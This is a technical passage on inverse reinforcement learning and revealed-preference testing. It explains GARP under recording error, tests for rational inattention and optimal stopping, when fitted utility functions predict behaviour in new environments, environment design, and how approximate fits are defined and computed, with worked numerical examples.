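A consistent shopper can seem to violate GARP if the observer records the baskets inaccurately. Krishnamurthy faces this problem with radars, where a target's manoeuvres serve as the prices and the radar's response serves as the basket. The target can measure that response only with some error.

Suppose the observer records x̄_k = x_k + ε_k, where x_k is the true basket and ε_k is an error with a known distribution. The test statistic T* is the smallest T ≥ 0 for which some φ_k and positive λ_k satisfy, for every pair of purchases,

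φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k [p_k · (x̄_s − x̄_k) + T].

For a fixed T these inequalities are linear, so the observer can try different values of T and solve a linear program for each. If T* is zero, the recorded baskets need no correction. For the shopper with the conflicting purchases, T* is £4, because the smallest change that breaks the cycle is to ignore the £4 to spare in week 2. Strictly, ignoring any amount above £4 is enough. Afriat's index expresses the same gap as a share of the £20 budget.

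To test whether recording errors could explain a gap of this size, let M be the largest value of p_k · (ε_k − ε_s) over all pairs of purchases, or zero if every value is negative. A utility maximiser's true baskets satisfy Afriat's inequalities. Recording errors can make each cost difference too low by at most M, and adding M to the right-hand side always compensates for this, so T* ≤ M for any utility maximiser.

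The observer cannot see M but can simulate it from the distribution of the errors. The test rejects utility maximisation if at most a share γ of the simulated values of M are T* or higher. A maximiser's actual M is at least T*, so the test wrongly rejects a maximiser only when the actual M is in the top γ share of its distribution, which happens with probability at most γ.

For example, suppose the errors in the recorded numbers of packets are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one packet. M then reaches £4 about 21% of the time, so the observer does not reject utility maximisation at the 5% level. If the standard deviation is half a packet, M reaches £4 only about 1% of the time, and the observer rejects utility maximisation.

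This guarantee does not limit how often the observer wrongly accepts. Errors can by chance hide a real violation and make T* zero, so T* ≤ M does not imply utility maximisation, although Krishnamurthy states that it does. An observer who controls the prices can reduce this risk by choosing prices that make violations easier to detect. Krishnamurthy gives an algorithm that estimates the rate of missed violations by simulation and adjusts the prices step by step, but it may stop at prices that are only locally optimal.

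### When gathering information is costly

In models of *rational inattention*, a person first chooses how accurately to observe the state of the world, at a cost, and then acts on what they learn. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean found a test for this behaviour, which Krishnamurthy presents as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

The person acts in at least two environments. All of them have the same possible states, with the same prior probabilities, and the same available actions, signals and cost of attention. The reward r_m(x, a) for taking action a in state x may vary with the environment m. The observer doesn't see the signals, but knows the true states and how often the person takes each action in each state.

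The first condition applies within each environment. Whenever the person takes action a, no other action b may have a higher expected reward, given how likely each state is when the person takes a:

Σ p_m(x | a) [r_m(x, a) − r_m(x, b)] ≥ 0, summing over the states x.

The second condition compares environments. Let R(m, l) be the expected reward in environment m for someone who makes the best use of the information revealed by behaviour in environment l. For any cycle of environments, the sum of the rewards R(m, m) must be at least as large as the sum of the rewards R(m, l), where l is the environment after m in the cycle. Otherwise, the person could have gained by rearranging their attention across the environments. The condition does not include the cost of attention because the rearrangement uses the same levels of attention, which leaves the total cost unchanged.

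For example, an inspector might judge whether items are good or faulty, when both are equally likely. A correct judgement earns £1 in the first environment and £10 in the second, and a mistake earns nothing. If the inspector is right 90% of the time in the first environment and 70% in the second, the expected rewards are £0.90 and £7, or £7.90 in total. Swapping the two levels of attention would give £0.70 and £9, or £9.70 in total, at the same overall cost, so no cost of attention can make the inspector's behaviour optimal. With the accuracies reversed, the behaviour would be optimal if the higher accuracy cost between £0.20 and £2 more than the lower one.

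This test works because the observer knows the rewards. If both the rewards and the cost of attention are unknown, a constant reward with no cost of attention can explain any behaviour, unless the observer requires the behaviour to pass the test by a margin, as Krishnamurthy suggests. Even with a margin, an observer who didn't know the inspector's payments could explain the behaviour by supposing that mistakes mattered more in the first environment.

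Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy apply the same conditions to people who gather evidence one piece at a time until they stop and decide. A rule for when to stop determines how much the person will know at the end and the average cost of gathering the evidence, so choosing a rule is like choosing a level of attention. Only the cost of the final decision varies between environments, and the observer doesn't need to know when the person stopped.

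This test compares only the strategies that the person used in at least one environment. This doesn't limit the test when attention is costly, because the observer can assign a prohibitive cost to every level of attention that the person never chose. The observer has less freedom in a stopping problem, where the cost of a strategy must follow from the costs of the individual observations.

The stopping test becomes more informative if the observer also knows how long the person takes. Suppose the inspector runs repeated checks on each item, averaging 4 checks with a 10% error rate in one environment and 9 checks with a 5% error rate in another. The first strategy is at least as good as the second only if avoiding a mistake is worth at most 100 checks, and the second is at least as good as the first only if avoiding a mistake is worth at least 100 checks. Both conditions can hold because avoiding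 a mistake may be worth a different number of checks in each environment. If the inspector instead made more mistakes when running more checks, the slower strategy could not be optimal, however many checks avoiding a mistake was worth.

Krishnamurthy gives a similar test for someone searching several places for a hidden object. The cost of searching each place varies between environments, while the prior probability that the object is in each place and the chance of overlooking it stay the same.

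| Test | Same in every environment | Varies between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer purchases | Utility of each basket | Prices and income |
| Costly attention | Prior, available signals and actions, cost of attention | Rewards |
| Optimal stopping | Prior, quality of evidence, cost of continuing | Cost of the final decision |
| Optimal search | Prior, chance of overlooking the object | Cost of searching each place |

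As given here, all three Bayesian tests assume that the observer knows the relevant probabilities or averages exactly. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also derive bounds on the error rates when the observer has a finite number of trials.

None of these Bayesian tests checks for a common utility function. If the observer required the rewards to be the same everywhere, nothing would distinguish one environment from another. The observer can instead describe the outcomes more finely, as payments, and require each payment to have the same utility in every environment. In the first inspector example, let u(0), u(1) and u(10) be the utilities of earning nothing, £1 and £10. The second condition then reduces to u(1) ≥ u(10), so the observer can reject the behaviour knowing only that the inspector prefers £10 to £1.

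## Does a utility function that fits the observed environments predict behaviour in a new one?

An observer who finds one utility function that fits all the observed environments usually wants to use it to predict the expert's behaviour in a new one. Even when the fit is exact, many other functions normally fit equally well, and they can imply different behaviour in the new environment. The data support a prediction only if every function that fits implies it.

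### When past choices settle a new one

Suppose a fully optimal expert prefers a small prize to a 60% chance of a large one, but prefers an 80% chance of the large prize to the small one. If winning nothing has utility 0 and the large prize has utility 1, the small prize must have a utility between 0.6 and 0.8. Any utility in that range predicts that the expert will take the small prize over a 50% chance of the large one. But the prediction for a 70% chance depends on the small prize's exact utility. The expert would gamble if it were 0.65 and take the small prize if it were 0.75.

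A theorem that Gyula Farkas published in 1902 extends this reasoning to any number of states and environments. Let g be the occupancy difference between two policies in the new environment, and let the vectors δ be the expert's occupancy differences in the observed ones. Any linear restriction on the utility class, such as the assumption that the large prize is better than nothing, adds another δ. Exactly one of these is true:

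- g equals a weighted sum Σ w δ in which no weight is negative;
- some reward function r satisfies r · δ ≥ 0 for every δ, but r · g < 0.

If g is such a sum, then r · g = Σ w (r · δ) is at least zero for every reward function r that fits, so all of these reward functions rank the two policies the same way. If g is not such a sum, let p be the closest such sum to g. The reward function r = p − g then fits every observation but ranks the two policies in the opposite order.

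| Comparison | Small prize | Large prize | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: small prize over a 60% chance | 1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Observed: 80% chance over the small prize | −1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New: small prize over a 50% chance | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| New: small prize over a 70% chance | 1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Weighting the observed choices by 1.5 and 0.5 gives the row for the 50% chance, so the data settle that comparison. The row for the 70% chance would need weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and a negative weight amounts to reversing a choice the expert made. Predicting the gamble instead swaps the signs but still leaves one weight negative, so the data don't settle this comparison in either direction.

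An observer who had seen just the 60% choice could predict the choice at 50% only by assuming that the large prize is better than getting nothing. Without that assumption, the expert's utilities could be 1 for getting nothing, 0.45 for the small prize and 0 for the large prize. An expert with these utilities would also decline the gamble at 60% but accept it at 50%. The second observed choice makes the assumption unnecessary, because the two choices together imply that the large prize is at least as good as getting nothing.

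The theorem also covers choices over time. The worker left the old job when γ was 0.9 and stayed when it was 0.5. Leaving is optimal when the worker values a year in the new job at 1/γ or more, so that value must be between 10/9 and 2. We can therefore predict that the worker will leave for any γ above 0.9 and stay for any γ below 0.5, but we can't predict the choice for values of γ in between.

The observer can check a comparison by using a linear program to minimise r · g over all rewards between −1 and 1 that fit the data. If the minimum is zero, no reward that fits the data reverses the comparison. If it is negative, the solution is a reward that does. To predict a whole policy, the observer can compute the best policy in the new environment for any reward that fits the data, then check that policy against each one-step departure from it.

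The observer cannot predict anything about a prize that never appeared in the data without assuming something that links it to the other prizes. Every δ has a zero entry for that prize, so no weighted sum of the δs gives a comparison that involves it. If the prizes are sums of money, assuming that more is better may be enough.

This method fails if no sensible utility function fits. The expert in the first example of a conflict declined a 90% chance of the large prize and accepted a 50% chance. Together with the assumption that the large prize is better than nothing, these choices imply that, for any two of the three prizes, each is at least as good as the other. Taken literally, the method then predicts that the expert will be indifferent to everything. The observer should therefore test whether a sensible common utility function fits before making predictions.

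### Predicting partly random choices

For entropy-regularised experts, predictions depend on the rank of the matrix M that links the experts' value functions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts who share a reward determines that reward up to a constant exactly when M has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. For N experts, the required rank is NS − 1.

When two environments differ only in the discount factor, the condition is that the expert's actions can affect the expected next value of every non-constant function of the state. The earlier example with a warm and a cold room meets this condition because staying and switching lead to different rooms.

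Solving the equations for the two policies that had a common reward, with λ = 1, gives three differences in immediate reward:

- Staying in the warm room is worth 0.61 more than switching out of it.
- Staying in the cold room is worth 0.09 more than switching out of it.
- Staying in the warm room is worth 1.66 more than staying in the cold room.

These differences determine the policy for every other discount factor. At γ = 0.7, for example, the odds of staying should be about 5.6 to 1 in the warm room and 1 to 2.8 in the cold room. An observer who had seen only the policy at γ = 0.5 could predict that the product of the two odds would be 2, but not the odds for each room.

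An observer can sometimes predict an expert's behaviour in a new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with two experts gives the right policy in a third environment exactly when adding that environment to the system raises the rank by S, the number of states. The third environment adds S unknowns, one value for each state. If the rank also rises by S, the set of solutions has the same dimension as before, so a third expert's behaviour could not rule out any reward that fits the first two. The observer can check this before watching any expert, because the rank depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors.

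The behaviour of two experts who act in the same environment with different discount factors is enough to predict behaviour at any third discount factor if some action commutes with all the others. Two actions commute if the order in which the expert takes them does not affect where the expert ends up. Rolland and colleagues give an example without such an action where the prediction can fail.

They also prove that if the state includes a variable that depends only on its own previous value, such as the weather, no number of experts can identify the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. A bonus for sunny days, for instance, adds the same amount to every policy's total reward within an environment, so behaviour cannot reveal it. The bonus also doesn't affect predictions as long as the weather stays outside the expert's control. If the expert could move somewhere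 sunnier, the bonus would affect predictions, but past behaviour would not reveal its size.

Rolland and colleagues tested these results on simulated experts. In the 100 random pairs of environments mentioned earlier, the rank was always 2S − 1, so two experts were enough to identify the reward. Two experts were also enough in a grid of 100 squares where moves sometimes go astray, whether the environments differed in how often this happened (40% or 20% of the time) or only in the discount factor.

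Rolland and colleagues then added wind to the grid, which pushed the expert one extra step in a random direction and raised the number of states to 400. Watching more experts, each with a different distribution of wind directions, reduced the ambiguity in the reward but never removed it. After four experts, another would have added no information about the reward, and the recovered reward gave the right policy for wind distributions that the observer had not seen. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

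In their investment model, productivity is the variable outside the firm's control, and the two observed environments had productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04. The rank of 552 left 248 free dimensions in the reward instead of one. Even so, the condition for prediction held in a third environment with shocks of size 0.6, 15 times the larger observed size. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of the model's three features, the matrix had 803 columns and a rank of 803, so the observer could recover the weights exactly.

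If the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, small errors can make two identical environments look different and so raise the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the matrix, which measures how close it is to losing another rank, to exceed a threshold proportional to the estimation error.

The rank conditions depend only on the environments, so they can hold even if the two experts share no reward. The predictions then come from a compromise reward that fits neither expert. But when the condition for prediction holds, comparing the predictions with a third expert's behaviour is a demanding test of whether the experts share a reward, even if more than one reward remains possible.

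### A known reward and an unknown attitude to risk

In Lazzati and Metelli's model, the observer knows the reward, such as a sum of money, but not U, the utility of the total reward. U must be strictly increasing and has fixed values at both ends of its range. Knowing the reward does not prevent the problems described above.

For example, suppose someone chooses £50 for certain over a 25% chance of £100. If U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 1, this choice shows only that U(50) is at least 0.25. If the chance rises to 50%, the only optimal choice is to gamble if U(50) is 0.4 and to take the £50 if it is 0.6.

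Lazzati and Metelli prove that changing the reward can also produce such complete disagreement. If the certain payment falls to £20 and the chance stays at 25%, the decision depends on U(20), and the original choice shows only that U(20) is less than U(50).

The ambiguity also affects how the observer evaluates behaviour in the original environment. In the example, one utility function that fits might assign 0.3 to the certain £50 and another might assign 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two such functions can differ by 1 in the value they assign to a policy, on a scale from 0 to the number of steps.

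The positive result requires far more data. With at least three states, two actions and two steps, an observer can determine U completely from the optimal behaviour in every possible environment, with every possible reward. The observer must know all the deterministic optimal policies in each environment, because ties between policies reveal exact values of U. For example, if taking £50 and gambling on a 40% chance of £100 are both optimal, then U(50) must be 0.4.

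No real observer could collect this much data, but the result shows that varying the environment can remove the ambiguity in principle. The result assumes that a single U explains all the behaviour. If one tie implied that U(50) was 0.4 and another implied that it was 0.5, no utility function would fit.

### Acting when the fits disagree

Someone acting for the expert may need to choose a policy before there is enough data to determine what the expert would do. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides the existing methods into three groups. Suppose the small prize is worth between 0.6 and 0.8, and the alternative is a 75% chance of the large prize.

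- Best-case methods use any reward that fits. If the one they find values the small prize at 0.78, they take it.
- Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss. Taking the small prize could lose 0.15 and gambling could lose 0.05, so the safest policy is to gamble with probability 75%, which keeps the expected loss to at most 0.0375.
- Average-case methods minimise the average loss. If all values from 0.6 to 0.8 are equally likely, the average is 0.7 and these methods gamble.

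Average-case methods need only the average reward, because expected reward is linear in r. The difficulty is deciding which rewards to treat as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that a common choice, all rewards between −1 and 1, favours policies that are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. They propose distributions that don't favour any policy in this way and derive formulas for the average reward.

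These methods are ways to decide under uncertainty, and they provide no further evidence about what the expert would do. If no reward fits the data, the set they choose from is empty.

### Choosing environments that narrow the feasible set

An observer who can choose the next environment should usually pick one where the remaining utility functions disagree. Amin and Singh show how quickly this works when the observer can set the transition probabilities freely and rewards depend only on the state. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the expert choose between staying in a state and moving to its partner. One environment can contain many pairs, so this eliminates half the candidates for the best state. Repeating the process finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.

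In each of the other states, the expert then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds separately for each state, and each choice halves the range of possible rewards for that state. With 1,000 states, the observer needs about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 10 more to measure all the others to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

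Most observers have to choose from a limited list of environments, and Amin and Singh propose a greedy algorithm for them. For each environment, the algorithm considers the least informative behaviour the expert could show and how much volume that behaviour would remove from the feasible set. It picks the environment where this volume is largest. An environment never removes more volume later in the process than it would have removed earlier. Amin and Singh use this property to prove that n ln(V/ε) greedy choices remove at least the volume that the best plan with n choices can guarantee to remove, minus ε, where V is an upper bound on the starting volume.

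One test of the approach used simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. For the best method that used only one maze, the largest error in any square's value averaged more than 5.

If the expert's choices conflict, the volume of the feasible set falls to zero. The observer can detect this, but the algorithm measures success by how much volume it removes, so the conflict registers as a complete success.

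*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the observer another tool, a known reward for each task that is added to the person's own unknown reward. For example, the task reward might be for parking a car, while the unknown reward covers courtesy to other drivers. The observer can keep the transition probabilities the same and let the person choose, in each state, between staying there and moving to a fixed reference state. By raising or lowering the task reward, the observer can measure all the unknown rewards at once with the same halving method, so the number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states. Unlike changes to the transition probabilities, task rewards also fix the units of the unknown reward, because their sizes are known.

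The same paper considers a learner that has no control over the tasks. For each task the learner proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an *ellipsoid* (a stretched sphere in many dimensions) that contains all the rewards not yet ruled out, and chooses each policy as if the reward at the centre were correct.

Each mistake rules out the centre and everything on one side of it. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, which always has a smaller volume than the old one. The true reward and a small region around it always stay inside, so the number of mistakes cannot exceed

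2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε),

where d is the number of unknown rewards. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

The guarantee holds for any sequence of tasks, but it limits only the number of wrong predictions, so the learner may never identify the reward. If every task is the same, for example, the learner can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more.

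The proof assumes that some reward between −1 and 1 explains all the person's demonstrations and corrections. If none does, the ellipsoid keeps shrinking around rewards that don't fit, and the mistakes may never stop. The bound can therefore be used to test this assumption, though slowly, because more than 1,065 mistakes in the example would show that no such reward exists.

### Choosing environments by expected loss

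Reducing the volume of the feasible set can waste effort on details that don't affect behaviour. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead looks for the environment where the current estimate is likely to perform worst. The method starts with a probability distribution over rewards and repeats these steps:

1. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest average loss across the plausible rewards.
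2. Choose the environment where this loss is highest.
3. Watch the expert there and update the distribution.

If the loss falls to zero in every environment, the average reward gives a policy that is optimal for all the rewards that are still plausible.

In one experiment, the expert had to reach any one of three goals in a maze while avoiding lava, and the observer could move the obstacles. After choosing three mazes and watching the expert twice in each, the observer had located all three goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, so the observer never learned about the other two. The observer also failed to find all the goals when the obstacles were placed randomly, partly because some of those mazes had no solution.

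A second version of the method handles problems too large for exact calculation. The table shows how well the learned behaviour performed in environments the observer had not seen, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level. The last three tasks use simulated bodies with altered gravity or body parts. Every method had 50 demonstrations.

| Task | Environments chosen by expected loss | Environments chosen at random | One environment | Direct copying from one environment |
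|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning a reward from several environments worked better than learning it from one, although in the maze this was clear only when the environments were carefully selected. The evidence that careful selection helps is weaker. Careful selection did better than random selection in two tasks and worse in the other two, and no difference was more than twice its standard error. In Swimmer, copying the expert directly did best, because the same movements worked in all the environments.

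This method always produces an answer, even if no reward explains the expert's behaviour. It assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes, so every reward gives the observed behaviour some probability. With enough data, the distribution over rewards can settle on a compromise reward. The expected loss then falls towards zero, even though this reward may predict the expert's choices badly.

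*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee for entropy-regularised experts whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

Once the estimate is good enough, the loss from using it in the worst available environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available, although a longer list requires a longer first phase. In an environment outside the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations the observer collects, because some aspects of the reward may affect behaviour there but in none of the available environments.

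In an experiment with 100 random mazes, a version of the method that skipped the first phase was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes was after 100. The full method caught up with this version after about 60 demonstrations. Both often picked mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. In such a maze, an entropy-regularised expert wanders evenly among the squares it can reach, which shows that they are equally valuable.

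The benefit of careful selection depends on how much the environments differ, measured by the *principal angles* between the aspects of the reward that each environment leaves undetermined. In the experiments, careful selection made no difference when 10 environments all revealed the same information. When some were much more informative than others, the average worst-case loss in 1,000 new environments was 0.13 for the version without the first phase, 0.17 for the method from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 0.20 for cycling and 0.24 for a single environment.

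The guarantee assumes that one reward explains the expert's behaviour everywhere. The paper extends the guarantee to experts who depart from the assumed model, with an added error that grows with the departure. So this method also returns a reward when none fits exactly.

### Teaching a known reward

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a teacher who knows the reward and wants to teach it with as few examples as possible. The teacher can demonstrate good behaviour, compare two courses of action, correct the learner or stop it. Each example gives the learner one or more linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy.

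The teacher first lists every inequality that any example in any training environment could provide. The teacher then repeatedly adds the environment that covers the most remaining inequalities, until the chosen environments cover the whole list, and selects individual examples from those environments in the same way.

Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited examples from one environment leave some ambiguity if a second environment allows comparisons that are not weighted sums, with positive or negative weights, of comparisons in the first. They also show that the best kind of example depends on how many examples are available. Demonstrations narrowed the feasible set most when there were five examples, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited examples, comparisons narrow the set more than demonstrations do, since they can also rank courses of action that are not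 optimal.

The tests used sets of 50 small grids, with 10 of each set kept for evaluation. The learner behaved optimally in all the evaluation grids, whereas a learner given the same number of randomly chosen examples had substantial losses. With demonstrations, the method used an average of 4.3 environments, compared with 5.2 for random selection. In a second set of tasks with lava, losses were close to zero and the averages were 5.5 and 7.1.

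The inequalities cannot conflict in this setting, because they all come from a reward the teacher already knows. The results show how few environments can be enough when a common reward exists, but an observer of a real person couldn't list the inequalities in advance.

### Choosing environments that could reveal a conflict

The halving method cannot detect when no single utility function explains the expert's choices. Each new gamble has odds within the remaining range, so some value in that range fits whichever answer the expert gives. The observer would still infer a precise reward if the expert made every choice by tossing a coin.

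To test whether a single utility function fits all the expert's choices, the observer has to include choices for which every remaining candidate makes the same prediction. Suppose two earlier choices place the value of the small prize between 0.6 and 0.8. Every value in that range predicts that the expert will choose the small prize over a 50% chance of the large one. If the expert does so, the range stays the same, but if the expert accepts the gamble, no value fits all three choices. By contrast, the best environments for estimating a utility function are those where the candidates make different predictions.

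With simple gambles, the observer has to divide a limited number of questions between these two purposes. A large environment, such as a maze, can serve both because it may contain some choices that the observer can predict from earlier behaviour and others that the observer can't.

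## How is an approximate fit defined and computed?

An exact fit can depend on a single choice. Suppose an expert faces one of 1,000 equally likely states and chooses once between action 1 and action 2. In every state, action 1 has the same unknown reward θ, between −1 and 1, and action 2 has a reward of 0. If the expert takes action 1 in every state, any θ from 0 to 1 explains the behaviour. If the expert takes action 2 in just one state, only θ = 0 explains it, because the expert is then indifferent between the actions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) use a similar example in *Reward Compatibility* to prove that finding the exact feasible set can require at least one observation of the expert for every state. Yet if θ is 1, the exception lowers the expert's average reward by only 0.001.

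### The optimality gap and the tolerance

Lazzati and colleagues therefore grade reward functions by the optimality gap. In environment i, where the expert's occupancy measure is d_i, the gap is

gap_i(r) = (the highest value of r · d that any policy can attain) − r · d_i.

Their example is a person who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and eats the muffin. A reward function that assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup has a gap of 0.01. If it assigned 0 to the muffin, the gap would be 1. Neither function is in the feasible set, but the one with the smaller gap describes the person much better. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup leaves the gap unchanged, which is reasonable because we can't infer from the person's choice how those two compare.

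The *enlarged feasible set* for a tolerance Δ contains every reward function with a gap of at most Δ. With Δ = 0, it is the ordinary feasible set. In the example with 1,000 states, a tolerance of 0.001 admits every θ from 0 to 1, whether or not the expert makes the exception.

### Adding the gaps or taking the largest

With several environments, the observer has to combine their gaps. Lazzati and Metelli add them up and accept a utility function if the sum is at most Δ. The observer could instead require the largest gap to be at most Δ, which is equivalent to intersecting the enlarged feasible sets of the separate environments. Kim and colleagues do the same for several demonstrators, with a separate tolerance for each.

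The two rules differ in the first example of a conflict. In environment A, the expert preferred the small prize to a 90% chance of the large one. In environment B, the expert preferred a 50% chance of the large prize to the small one. If winning nothing is worth 0, the large prize 1 and the small prize x, the gap is 0.9 − x in A and x − 0.5 in B, or zero where these are negative.

| Value of the small prize, x | Gap in A | Gap in B | Sum | Largest |
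|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sum of the two gaps is 0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 0.9, so it is the same whether one environment fits perfectly and the other badly or both fit moderately well. The larger gap is smallest at x = 0.7, where it is 0.2.

The sum also depends on how often the observer sees each environment. If the data contain environment A ten times and B once, the sum is smallest at x = 0.9, which fits A exactly and leaves the whole gap in B. Repetition doesn't affect the largest gap, which is still minimised at x = 0.7. Minimising the largest gap therefore gives rare environments as much weight as common ones, but one badly recorded environment can determine the result. The sum can also grow with the number of environments. Twenty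 gaps of 0.02 add up to 0.4, the same total as the conflict between A and B, so a tolerance that is reasonable for two environments may be too strict for twenty.

### The smallest workable tolerance

The observer can also compute the smallest tolerance at which some utility function fits. For the largest gap, this means solving

minimise t, subject to r · (d_alternative − d_expert) ≤ t for every alternative policy in every environment,

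with r restricted to the chosen class. If linear constraints define the class, this is a linear program. It resembles the exact test, with t in place of −ε, but the class must now exclude the zero reward, which would always achieve t = 0.

To avoid listing every policy, the observer can again use an unknown value v(s) for each state and require v(s₀) − r · d_expert ≤ t. Kim and colleagues use one set of values for all their demonstrators because they share an environment, but when there are several environments, each needs its own set. To minimise the sum of the gaps instead, the observer gives each environment its own t and minimises the sum of the t values.

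The class must exclude constant rewards too. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, but a constant reward can meet both conditions. The smallest tolerance in their class is therefore always zero. The prize example avoids this by fixing the value of getting nothing and the value of the large prize.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program that proves how good a solution can be. Here the dual assigns a non-negative weight w to each comparison between the expert's policy and an alternative, with the weights adding up to one. For any reward function, the largest gap is at least the weighted average

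r · Σ w (d_alternative − d_expert).

The lowest value of this average over all reward functions in the class is therefore a lower bound on the smallest workable tolerance. The dual problem is to find the weights that give the highest lower bound. If the class is bounded, the highest lower bound equals the smallest workable tolerance.

In the prize example, the best weights are one half for each environment. If a coin toss decides which environment the expert faces, the expert's choices and the rejected options lead to these chances:

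| | Small prize | Large prize | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's choices | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Rejected options | 50% | 45% | 5% |

The rejected options replace a 20% chance of nothing with a 20% chance of the large prize, so they are worth 0.2 more whatever the small prize is worth. No value of x can therefore reduce the largest gap below 0.2. Since x = 0.7 achieves 0.2, it is the best compromise.

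An environment gets a positive weight only if its gap equals the largest one. If the expert had also accepted a 95% chance of the large prize over the small one, x = 0.7 would explain that choice easily, and its weight would be zero. The weights thus show the observer which environments are most in conflict. When the observer minimises the sum, the weights can add up to one in each environment separately, and weights of 1 and 1 prove that the sum cannot be less than 0.4. (Afriat's efficiency index plays a similar role for purchases but measures the conflict as a share of the budget.)

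### A tolerance needs a scale

If the large prize were worth 0.1 instead of 1 and the small prize 0.07 instead of 0.7, the expert's preferences would be the same, but each gap would be 0.02 instead of 0.2. The behaviour would then fit within a tolerance of 0.05, which it didn't before. If the observer doesn't fix the scale, any behaviour fits within any positive tolerance.

In an earlier paper, *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli consider dividing the expert's expected reward by the best attainable one. This ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale, though not on the units. At x = 0.7, the expert in environment A attains 0.7/0.9, or 78% of the best value. Adding 9 to every utility changes no preference but raises the ratio to 9.7/9.9, or 98%.

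They show that any measure based only on these two values has one of these problems, unless it reports only which value is larger. This is because a change of units and zero point can turn any two unequal values into any other two in the same order. A measure that also uses a third value, such as that of the worst policy, can avoid both problems. But dividing the gap by the difference in value between the best and worst policies gives every wrong choice between two options the maximum score of 1, even when the two options are almost equally good.

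The observer therefore has to fix the scale before choosing a tolerance. Lazzati and Metelli do this by setting the utility of the lowest and highest possible total rewards. In the prize example, where getting nothing has utility 0 and getting the large prize has utility 1, a tolerance of 0.2 allows the expert to give up as much as a 20% chance of getting the large prize instead of nothing. If utility is an amount of money, the tolerance is too.

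The gaps also have to be comparable between environments. Suppose the worker from the earlier example had instead stayed in the old job when γ was 0.9 and left when it was 0.5. No value fits both choices, because a year in the new job would have to be worth at most 10/9 and at least 2. A value of 1.2 makes the larger of the two gaps as small as possible, at 0.8. If we multiply each gap by 1 − γ to turn totals into averages per step, the best value rises to about 1.43. Without this adjustment, the environment with γ = 0.9 counts for more because rewards there add up over a longer time.

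### Checking a candidate utility function

Lazzati and Metelli developed two algorithms for finding approximate fits in their model, where the reward is known but the utility U of the total reward is not. The observer has recordings of the expert in N environments, each with H steps, and can sample what happens after any action in any state.

An expert who cares about risk may act differently depending on how much reward has already accumulated, so both algorithms include the running total in the state. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with H, so the algorithms also round the rewards to a grid.

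The first algorithm, CATY-UL, decides whether a given utility function belongs to the enlarged feasible set:

1. Sample every action in every state equally often and estimate the transition probabilities.
2. In each environment, use the recordings to estimate how often the expert ends up with each total, and average U over these totals.
3. Work backwards from the last step to find the highest expected utility that any policy can attain in the estimated environment.
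4. Subtract the expert's average from this value to get the gap.
5. Add up the gaps and accept U if the sum is at most Δ.

With enough data, CATY-UL is very likely to classify U correctly if the true sum of the gaps is below Δ − ε or above Δ + ε. Between those values, it may give either answer. The guarantee requires a known limit L on how steeply U can rise.

The table shows how much data the algorithm needs in each environment, leaving out constants and logarithms. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

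| | Recordings of the expert | Samples of transitions |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | N²H²/ε² | N²SAH⁴/ε² |
| All candidates at once | N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ | N²S²AH⁵/ε² |

For one candidate, doubling the number of environments, N, quadruples the recordings needed in each, so the total is eight times as large. The sum of the gaps is accurate to within ε only if each gap is accurate to about ε/N, and making an estimate N times as accurate takes N² times as much data. If the observer used the largest gap instead of the sum, each gap would only need to be accurate to within ε, and the data needed in each environment would grow only logarithmically with N.

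### Searching for a utility function

The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, looks for a utility function that makes the sum of the gaps small. It estimates the transition probabilities and the distribution of the expert's totals in the same way, starts from any utility function in the class, and repeats these steps:

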